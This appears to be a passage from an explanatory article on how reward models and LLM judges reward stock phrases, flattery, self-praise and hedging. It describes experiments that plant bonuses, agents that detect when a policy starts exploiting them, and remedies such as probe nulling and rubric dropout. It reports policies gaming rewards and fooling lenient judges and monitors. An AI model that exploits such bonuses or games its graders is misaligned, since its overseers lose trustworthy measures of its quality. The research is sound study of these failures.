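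Several of the features concerned courtesies and admissions of error or ignorance. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its reward, and so did adding a statement that the user was right and the model was wrong. That statement also raised the reward for answers about Huckleberry Finn, whales and planets. "I don't know" lowered the reward. In one of the examples where that feature mattered most, removing it raised the score from 4.79 to 6.02. Later reward models similarly gave low scores to hedged answers, though "I don't know" differs from a hedged answer because it gives no answer.

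When Riggs and Brinkmann removed the three features linked to "You're right" and "I stand corrected", the reward fell but stayed above that of the plain answer, so the features did not account for the whole effect. They had also studied only the 2,000 answer pairs, out of about 155,000, with the largest differences in the model's scores. A slight preference for a common phrase would rarely produce such a large difference, so this selection could easily leave out the small bonuses that matter most for stock phrases.

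Two readers of the post raised further doubts. One counted phrases in the training data and found 165 pairs in which only the preferred answer contained "I don't know" and 230 in which only the rejected answer did. The penalty therefore has a source in the data, but the answer with the phrase was still preferred in 42% of those pairs, and the model may treat the phrase more sensibly in natural answers than in artificial ones. The other reader asked whether the method works better than what laboratories already do, which is to read high-scoring answers, guess what they have in common and test the guess by editing. Riggs replied that features also help to isolate an effect, because an edit may change several things that affect the score and the features can show which ones. Neither he nor the reader had compared the two methods.

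Later projects have used autoencoders at other points in the training chain. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) apply an autoencoder to seven preference datasets instead of to a reward model. They separate the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that its raters express. For example, if both answers in every pair open with "Certainly!", the data can't be used to tell whether raters like the phrase. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) applies the technique to the choices of LLM judges. Earlier studies of those choices had tested factors that researchers picked by hand.

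*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so developers can change the model's preferences by editing the weights in the part that produces the score. If such a model had a feature for sign-offs with a positive weight, a developer could lower that weight. But the weight would not measure the effect of adding "I hope this helps!" to an answer, because the feature might also respond to other friendly wording.

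Another method does not require access to activations. *RewardExplainer* (2026) took 50 pairs of answers scored by an open reward model, generated possible explanations for each preference, and filtered them by testing rewritten answers. Six possible biases remained, including one toward polished or prestigious language and one involving quantified uncertainty. Reward models that penalize "I'm not entirely sure" may therefore treat "about 80% likely" differently, perhaps because a number looks precise. Fifty pairs are too few to establish how common such a preference is.

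All these methods examine preferences or the models that learn them. They can find a bonus before it does any harm, but developers have to look at what the policy writes during training to learn whether it has begun to exploit the bonus.

### Finding the step where a phrase takes over

A training log may contain hundreds of thousands of answers, and in an ordinary run nobody knows when a bad habit began, so there is nothing to check a detector against. Wang and colleagues solved this by deliberately rewarding bad habits. CHERRL, the test environment where they gave a small Qwen model a bonus of 0.5 for praising itself, can reward other chosen features in the same way. The researchers record the rubric score and the bonus separately, so they can see when the policy starts getting the bonus instead of improving.

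They set the onset at the first step where the average gap between the total score and the rubric score had reached one threshold and the share of top-scoring answers containing the feature had reached another. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and shares from 15% to 30%, and used the step that came up most often.

In runs on medical questions, two of the planted features closely resembled sign-offs. One bonus rewarded closings with "feel free", and another rewarded polite or reassuring closings. The policy learned both within 100 steps, while self-praise took more than 450. Learning was fast once it started, with "feel free" rising from 20% of answers at step 93 to 60% at step 111. The model could already produce such wording on request almost every time. It managed a required three-part format in only 66% of attempts, and that format spread much more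 slowly. In two of the eight runs, the policy never learned the rewarded feature. One of these runs rewarded polite closings in answers to detailed instructions, where such closings are rare.

Ordinary evaluations could have missed the damage. On HealthBench, the model trained with a planted bonus for "feel free" scored 44.4, compared with 47.4 for a model trained without any planted bonus. On Arena-Hard, a general test graded by an LLM judge, the two scored 10.5 and 10.6. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge favored some of the habits the models had acquired.

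They then built an agent that used the log to find when the habit began. It had access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The agent sampled answers from the whole run, guessed what was changing, measured how often that feature occurred at different steps, and narrowed the search to the stretch where it rose. For comparison, a simpler monitor read three answers, with the model's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. The table covers the six runs in which the policy learned the habit.

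| Planted preference | Questions | Reference onset | Agent's estimate | Simple monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or reassuring closings | medical | 68 | 75 | missed |
| "Feel free" closings | medical | 91 | 86 | missed |
| "Empower" and related words | instructions | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Three-part format | instructions | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Self-praise | medical | 460 | 454 | missed |
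| Self-praise | instructions | 478 | 482 | 332 |

The simple monitor raised no alarm in either run with sign-offs, even when it was shown the scores. A single answer that ends with "feel free to ask" is unremarkable. The agent found all six habits because it compared early answers with late ones. Its largest error in estimating when a habit began was 82 steps, in the run with the three-part format. That format spread so gradually that its onset falls anywhere from step 301 to step 443, depending on which of the researchers' thresholds is used.

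Finding when a problem began is easier than identifying its cause. In the run that rewarded "feel free", the agent noted the phrase as evidence but labeled the problem as growing length. When it used a different language model, the agent called the same habit self-praise. A developer who acted on the first label might shorten the answers and leave the bonus for the phrase in place. Dating the onset correctly also depends on a thorough search. In a trial with another model, the agent looked mainly at the beginning and end of a run and reported an onset at step 631, more than 500 steps late.

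The planted bonuses make this an easier test than real training would be. Each run had a single bias worth half of the rubric's full score, whereas a real bonus of 0.02 would probably spread a phrase slowly, among many other changes. All six runs contained a habit to find, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm in a run without one. The agent also relies on the habit changing during reinforcement learning. If fine-tuning examples had already put "I hope this helps!" into 60% of answers before that stage began, the log might show no onset, and a developer would have to compare the model's answers with what people write in similar situations.

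## What removes the phrases, and at what cost

Developers can target a stock phrase in the preference data, the reward model, the rubric or the instructions given to the finished model. They can also filter the fine-tuning examples, as Hugging Face and Meta did, which removes phrases that came from those examples but does not change any bonus that a reward model has learned to give them. Researchers have tested most of the other remedies on broader features, such as length or jargon, so their effect on a phrase like "Great question!" often has to be inferred.

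### Adding pairs in which the feature loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct reward models with extra preference data, a method they call counterfactual data augmentation. For each feature, they proceeded as follows:

1. They labeled the answers in the Skywork preference data for the feature, such as jargon.
2. They picked out pairs in which neither answer had it.
3. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer to add the feature.
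4. They paired the original chosen answer with the rewritten one, which stayed marked as rejected.
5. They fine-tuned the reward model on 500 to 1,000 of these new pairs, with some ordinary Chatbot Arena pairs mixed in for lists and jargon.

Average miscalibration, or conflict with the human majority, fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often reward models and people favored the version with more of the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The results varied widely by feature:

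| Feature | Change in how often reward models favored it (points) | Change in conflict with people (points) | 95% interval for the change in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The whole improvement was on vagueness and jargon. For the other three features, conflict with people rose by an average of 1.7 points, which could easily be chance. On sycophancy, it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, because the reward models had favored the sycophantic version slightly less than people did even before the extra training. Human judgments on those pairs were close to random, so neither figure is strong evidence about flattery.

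Correcting the reward models hardly changed their general accuracy. RewardBench measures how often a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher. Scores on it stayed about the same when Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected for one feature at a time, and fell by about 0.9% when they corrected for length, jargon and vagueness together. They call RewardBench a coarse measure of usefulness, and they did not train a policy with the corrected models.

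Overcorrection is a risk with stock phrases, because a reward model can learn a regular pattern from a few pairs. In the invented dataset of 1,000 pairs, answers with praise won 225 of the 360 pairs in which only one answer had it. Adding 90 pairs in which praise loses would make wins and losses equal, at 225 each. If 500 were added instead, answers with praise would win only 26% of these pairs, and a reward model that could not detect quality would learn a penalty of about 1.04 for praise. At β = 0.1, that penalty would divide the odds of praise by more than 30,000, even where praise is deserved.

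A developer who wants a reward model to ignore praise could instead use minimal pairs, whose two answers differ only in the praise, and mark the version with praise as chosen in half of them. The Bradley-Terry loss on those pairs is smallest when the praise doesn't change the reward. Minimal pairs also teach the model more about the praise. In the pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues built, the rejected answer was usually worse to begin with, so a reward model could often rank the two correctly without learning anything about the added feature.

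### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues left the training data alone and edited the reward model's activations, the numbers that represent an answer inside it. To remove the penalty for hedges, they gave the model the same answers with and without "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They averaged the final layer's activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that stands for hedging. For any new answer with activations h, they then computed

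h′ = h − α(p·h)p

and let the model calculate the reward from h′. The product p·h measures how far the activations extend in the hedging direction, and α sets how much of that to remove. At α = 1 nothing of it remains. They call this nulling a probe.

Suppose the activations are two numbers and the reward is the first minus half the second. A plain answer at (3, 0) scores 3, and the same answer with a hedge, at (3, 2), scores 2. If the hedging direction is (0, 1), nulling it moves the hedged answer to (3, 0), so both versions score 3.

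In the real models, nulling nearly eliminated the loss of accuracy caused by hedging the right answer. The last two columns show how often each model preferred the plain version of a right answer to the hedged one after nulling, with the range across the four collections of questions.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost through the hedge, before (points) | After (points) | Preferred plain, when it could identify the right answer | Preferred plain, when it could not |
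|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 | 57–62% | 38–44% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 | 58–67% | 27–45% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 | 56–74% | 32–61% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 | 62–77% | 13–47% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 | 59–74% | 23–51% |

Nulling removed the blanket penalty on hedges and evidently exposed a more sensible preference. The reward models then mostly scored a plain answer higher when they could identify it as correct and a hedged one higher when they could not, although two Skywork models were exceptions on arithmetic. Before nulling, the hedged wrong answer outscored the plain wrong one in only one of the 20 combinations of model and question collection. Afterwards it did so in 14.

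Nulling also reduced length bias, including bias that earlier remedies had probably introduced. The old OpenAssistant model favored long answers. Newer models, whose developers had curated the data against that preference, penalized length so much that they sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long right one. On arithmetic, AllenAI's model picked the right answer 81% of the time when that answer was concise and 56% when it was verbose. Nulling raised the model's accuracy to about 76% when the right answer was verbose and barely changed it when the right answer was concise. Nulling only sometimes reduced the models' bias toward options in certain positions.

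Nulling did not work as well on agreement with the user. On one collection, it cut how often Skywork-Qwen-8B endorsed a user's wrong suggestion from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, it also cut how often the model accepted a correct suggestion, from 57.0% to 16.8%. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement shares its direction with useful information. "Great question!" is fixed wording, like the hedge they removed, so it might be as easy to null, but they did not test praise.

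They also found another bias that simple methods may not remove. Reward models gave slightly higher or lower scores to answers typical of a particular language model's style, with correlations of about 0.1 on average and 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. If "Certainly!" raises scores because it is typical of a familiar style, removing the word would leave the preference for the rest of that style.

Measured accuracy fell little, if at all. On RewardBench 2, the benchmark's successor, it averaged 70.1% both before and after nulling the hedge, and 69.3% after nulling length, position and uncertainty together with a probe for stated confidence. Fein and colleagues describe the corrected models as no worse within a margin of 5 points, which is generous, since about 5 points separate the top five models on the leaderboard.

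Nulling has two other side effects that matter when training with such a model. It can remove information along with bias. When Fein and colleagues attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to an answer, full nulling raised the correlation between the highest-scoring label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Nulling can also change the scale of the rewards. For one Skywork model, removing the hedging direction shrank the average gap between good and bad answers from 20.2 to 5.2. The formula for the optimal policy divides rewards by β, so this has about the same effect as quadrupling β. A developer who kept the old β would see every habit spread less, including good ones, and might credit the probe for an effect of the change in scale.

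Fein and colleagues did not train a policy with the edited models. Their closest test had the models pick the best of 64 answers to each arithmetic question. With length nulled, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

### Subtracting an estimated bonus

A simpler correction adjusts the reward model's scores without changing the model. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that a reward is the sum of the answer's quality and a bias that depends only on one measurable feature, such as length. They estimate the bias at a given length from the rewards of answers of similar length, then subtract it. In their tests, this raised the RewardBench scores of 33 reward models by 3.11 points on average, compared with 2.18 for a fixed penalty per character. Results for individual models ranged from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of 9.2. The method needs no training,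 and correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

This kind of calibration assumes that quality is unrelated to the feature, which is risky for a stock phrase. A phrase is either present or absent, so the estimated bias would be the difference between the average scores of answers with and without it. In the invented audit of "Great question!", this method would subtract the whole gap of 0.07, although the opener itself added only 0.02. Fein and colleagues found that nulling removed length bias better than this kind of calibration when a reward model had to choose among many answers to one prompt.

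### Changing the rubric

Developers who grade by rubric can add a rule against the unwanted phrase. The Rubric Anchors filter gives a score of zero to answers with opening praise or self-praise, and Meta's researchers added a criterion against long self-evaluations. Moonshot AI's rules for grading Kimi K2, a model released in July 2025, forbid opening compliments and explanations of why the answer is good. Moonshot warned that such grading may favor answers that sound confident. This could happen, for example, if a judge applies a ban on self-description to "I have not tested this code" as well as to "This is a complete solution".

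Such rules work only against tricks that someone has already noticed. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, propose a remedy that needs no list of phrases. At each training step, they remove a random share of the criteria from each rubric and compute the reward from the rest:

R = (sum of the weights of the kept criteria that the answer meets) / (sum of the weights of the kept criteria)

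Each training step grades all answers to the same prompt on the same criteria, because it compares them with one another. A trick that satisfies a generic criterion such as "well-organized" gets no reward at steps that leave that criterion out.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, both graded the models' answers to other questions. Without dropout, the largest model's medical score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. The table gives averages for that model over steps 400 to 600. False credits are criteria that GPT-4o-mini marked as met but the stronger judge rejected.

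| Questions | Criteria dropped | Best score from the stronger judge | Average late score | False credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | none | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| Medical | about 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 38.9% |
| Medical | about 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| Science | none | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Science | about 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| Science | about 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

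Dropout mainly slows the decline. The best scores are similar with and without it, so a developer who used the stronger judge and stopped at the peak would gain little from it. Even with half the criteria dropped, the science score fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria left the late score slightly below the baseline, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good.

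Most of these figures come from single runs. Yang and colleagues trained only one setup twice, a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions. Its scores late in training were 23.1% in one run and 26.2% in the other, a difference larger than any of the gains on medical questions. The 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance.

The mathematics of dropout suggests which stock phrases it could weaken. If an answer beats the average of its group by dₖ weighted points on criterion k, and each criterion drops out independently with probability f, the answer's lead before rescaling has

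mean (1 − f) · Σ dₖ and variance f(1 − f) · Σ dₖ²

Suppose one answer leads by 4 points on a single criterion because of a phrase, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both answers have an average lead of 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the answer with the phrase and 1 for the other. The phrase still earns as large a lead on average, but less consistently, which may slow the policy in learning to use it. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

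By the same reasoning, dropout might do little against "This response meets all requirements". If that sentence leads a lenient judge to give higher scores on every criterion, its advantage is spread across the criteria, as a better answer's would be. Using a stricter judge, as in the regrading of unsupported claims, or on-policy distillation before reinforcement learning addresses such claims more directly. Yang and colleagues did not count stock phrases, but they observed that the model trained without dropout filled its late answers with repeated headers and placeholder lists.

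Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria set the same requirement, dropping each with 50% probability removes that requirement only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit. This raised late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in their six comparisons. The largest gain came from the setup they trained twice, and in the earlier pair of runs ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher than grouped dropout.

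### Telling the finished model not to

The quickest remedy is an instruction in the system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation. In 2025, Anthropic's published system prompt for Claude told the model not to begin an answer by praising the user's question. As a stopgap, OpenAI similarly told Codex not to mention goblins. For later training, it removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered out examples with creature words.

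An instruction changes the model's input but not its weights, so a learned habit can return as soon as the instruction is removed. OpenAI published a command for users who want Codex to mention goblins again. It copies Codex's standing instructions to a temporary file, leaves out every line that contains "goblins", and starts Codex with the rest. Developers who use a model through its API may also see habits that the company's own app suppresses.

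An instruction can also hide a habit that is still growing. If it divides the odds of a phrase by 50, a model that would use the phrase in 20% of its answers without the instruction uses it in 0.5%. If the next model would use it in 60%, users see it in about 3%, which still looks harmless. A developer therefore also has to count the phrase without the instruction. OpenAI did not publish goblin rates with and without its instruction, so the strength of that instruction is unknown.

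### Whether the habit moves elsewhere

A ban on one phrase could push a policy toward its synonyms. Suppose that before training 2% of answers open with "Great question!", 1% with "Good question!" and 1% with "Interesting question!", and that the reward model adds 0.3 for any of them. At β = 0.1, the formula for the optimal policy raises the three openers to 23%, 11% and 11%. If the developer makes "Great question!" impossible, each of the others rises to 15%. Praise then opens 30% of answers, compared with 46% without the ban and 4% before training.

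Penalizing one feature can also push a model toward another that has little in common with it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a Skywork reward model and subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. Answers became shorter, but the Llama model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open trivia questions correctly. Its multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy remained at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change. The result held across four random seeds for each setting, but all the runs used the same policy and reward model.

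Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't reveal whether a bias has disappeared or moved. These tests measure how the corrected reward model scores existing answers, but the trained policy may write quite different ones. None of the 30 published works they reviewed on removing biases reported enough evidence to show that a bias had disappeared instead of moving. They recommend optimizing at least two starting policies against the corrected reward, then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the resulting answers.

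Their experiment concerns features, not synonyms, but it suggests correcting the bonus that the phrases share instead of targeting their wording. The hedging probe gives some reason to think this can work. Fein and colleagues built the probe from a single phrase, then looked at 257 cases on RewardBench 2 where correcting for it changed a reward model's choice. On a scale from 1 to 10, GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty of the newly preferred answers at 3.29, compared with 2.40 for those preferred before. The answers were not built around the probe's phrase, so the correction apparently affected other expressions of doubt.

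### Caveats worth keeping

A uniform penalty reduces useful warnings as well as empty ones. Suppose a model adds "see a doctor" to 90% of answers about dangerous symptoms and 50% of answers about trivial ones. A penalty of 0.3, at β = 0.1, would cut these rates to 31% and 5%. It would remove most of the unnecessary warnings, but also about two-thirds of the warnings about dangerous symptoms.

The nulling experiment is the best evidence that developers can avoid this trade for hedges, because the corrected models still distinguished between answers they could and could not identify as right. Disclaimers would need a different test, because their value depends on the danger, not on whether the answer is correct. A rubric can test for this by requiring the answer to name the symptoms that should send the reader to a doctor. For claims of verification, the grader needs the tool log, because a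 rule that forbids all such claims would delete "I ran all 12 tests and they passed" even when it is true.

### Users who want warmth

Some people miss friendliness when it is removed, as shown by the complaints that led OpenAI to restore "Good question". Prolific's votes suggest that genuine engagement and attention to the user's situation might satisfy many of them without stock praise. Those votes are observational, and a direct test would compare a plain answer, a warm answer without stock praise, and an equally warm answer that includes it.

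Rewarding a model for warmth with users who choose it can also change how it responds to everyone else, as the spread of goblin mentions beyond the Nerdy personality suggests. A style instruction doesn't spread this way during use, because it doesn't change the model's weights. For the same reason, it does little to remove a learned habit, but it lets one user have "Good question!" without giving it to other users.
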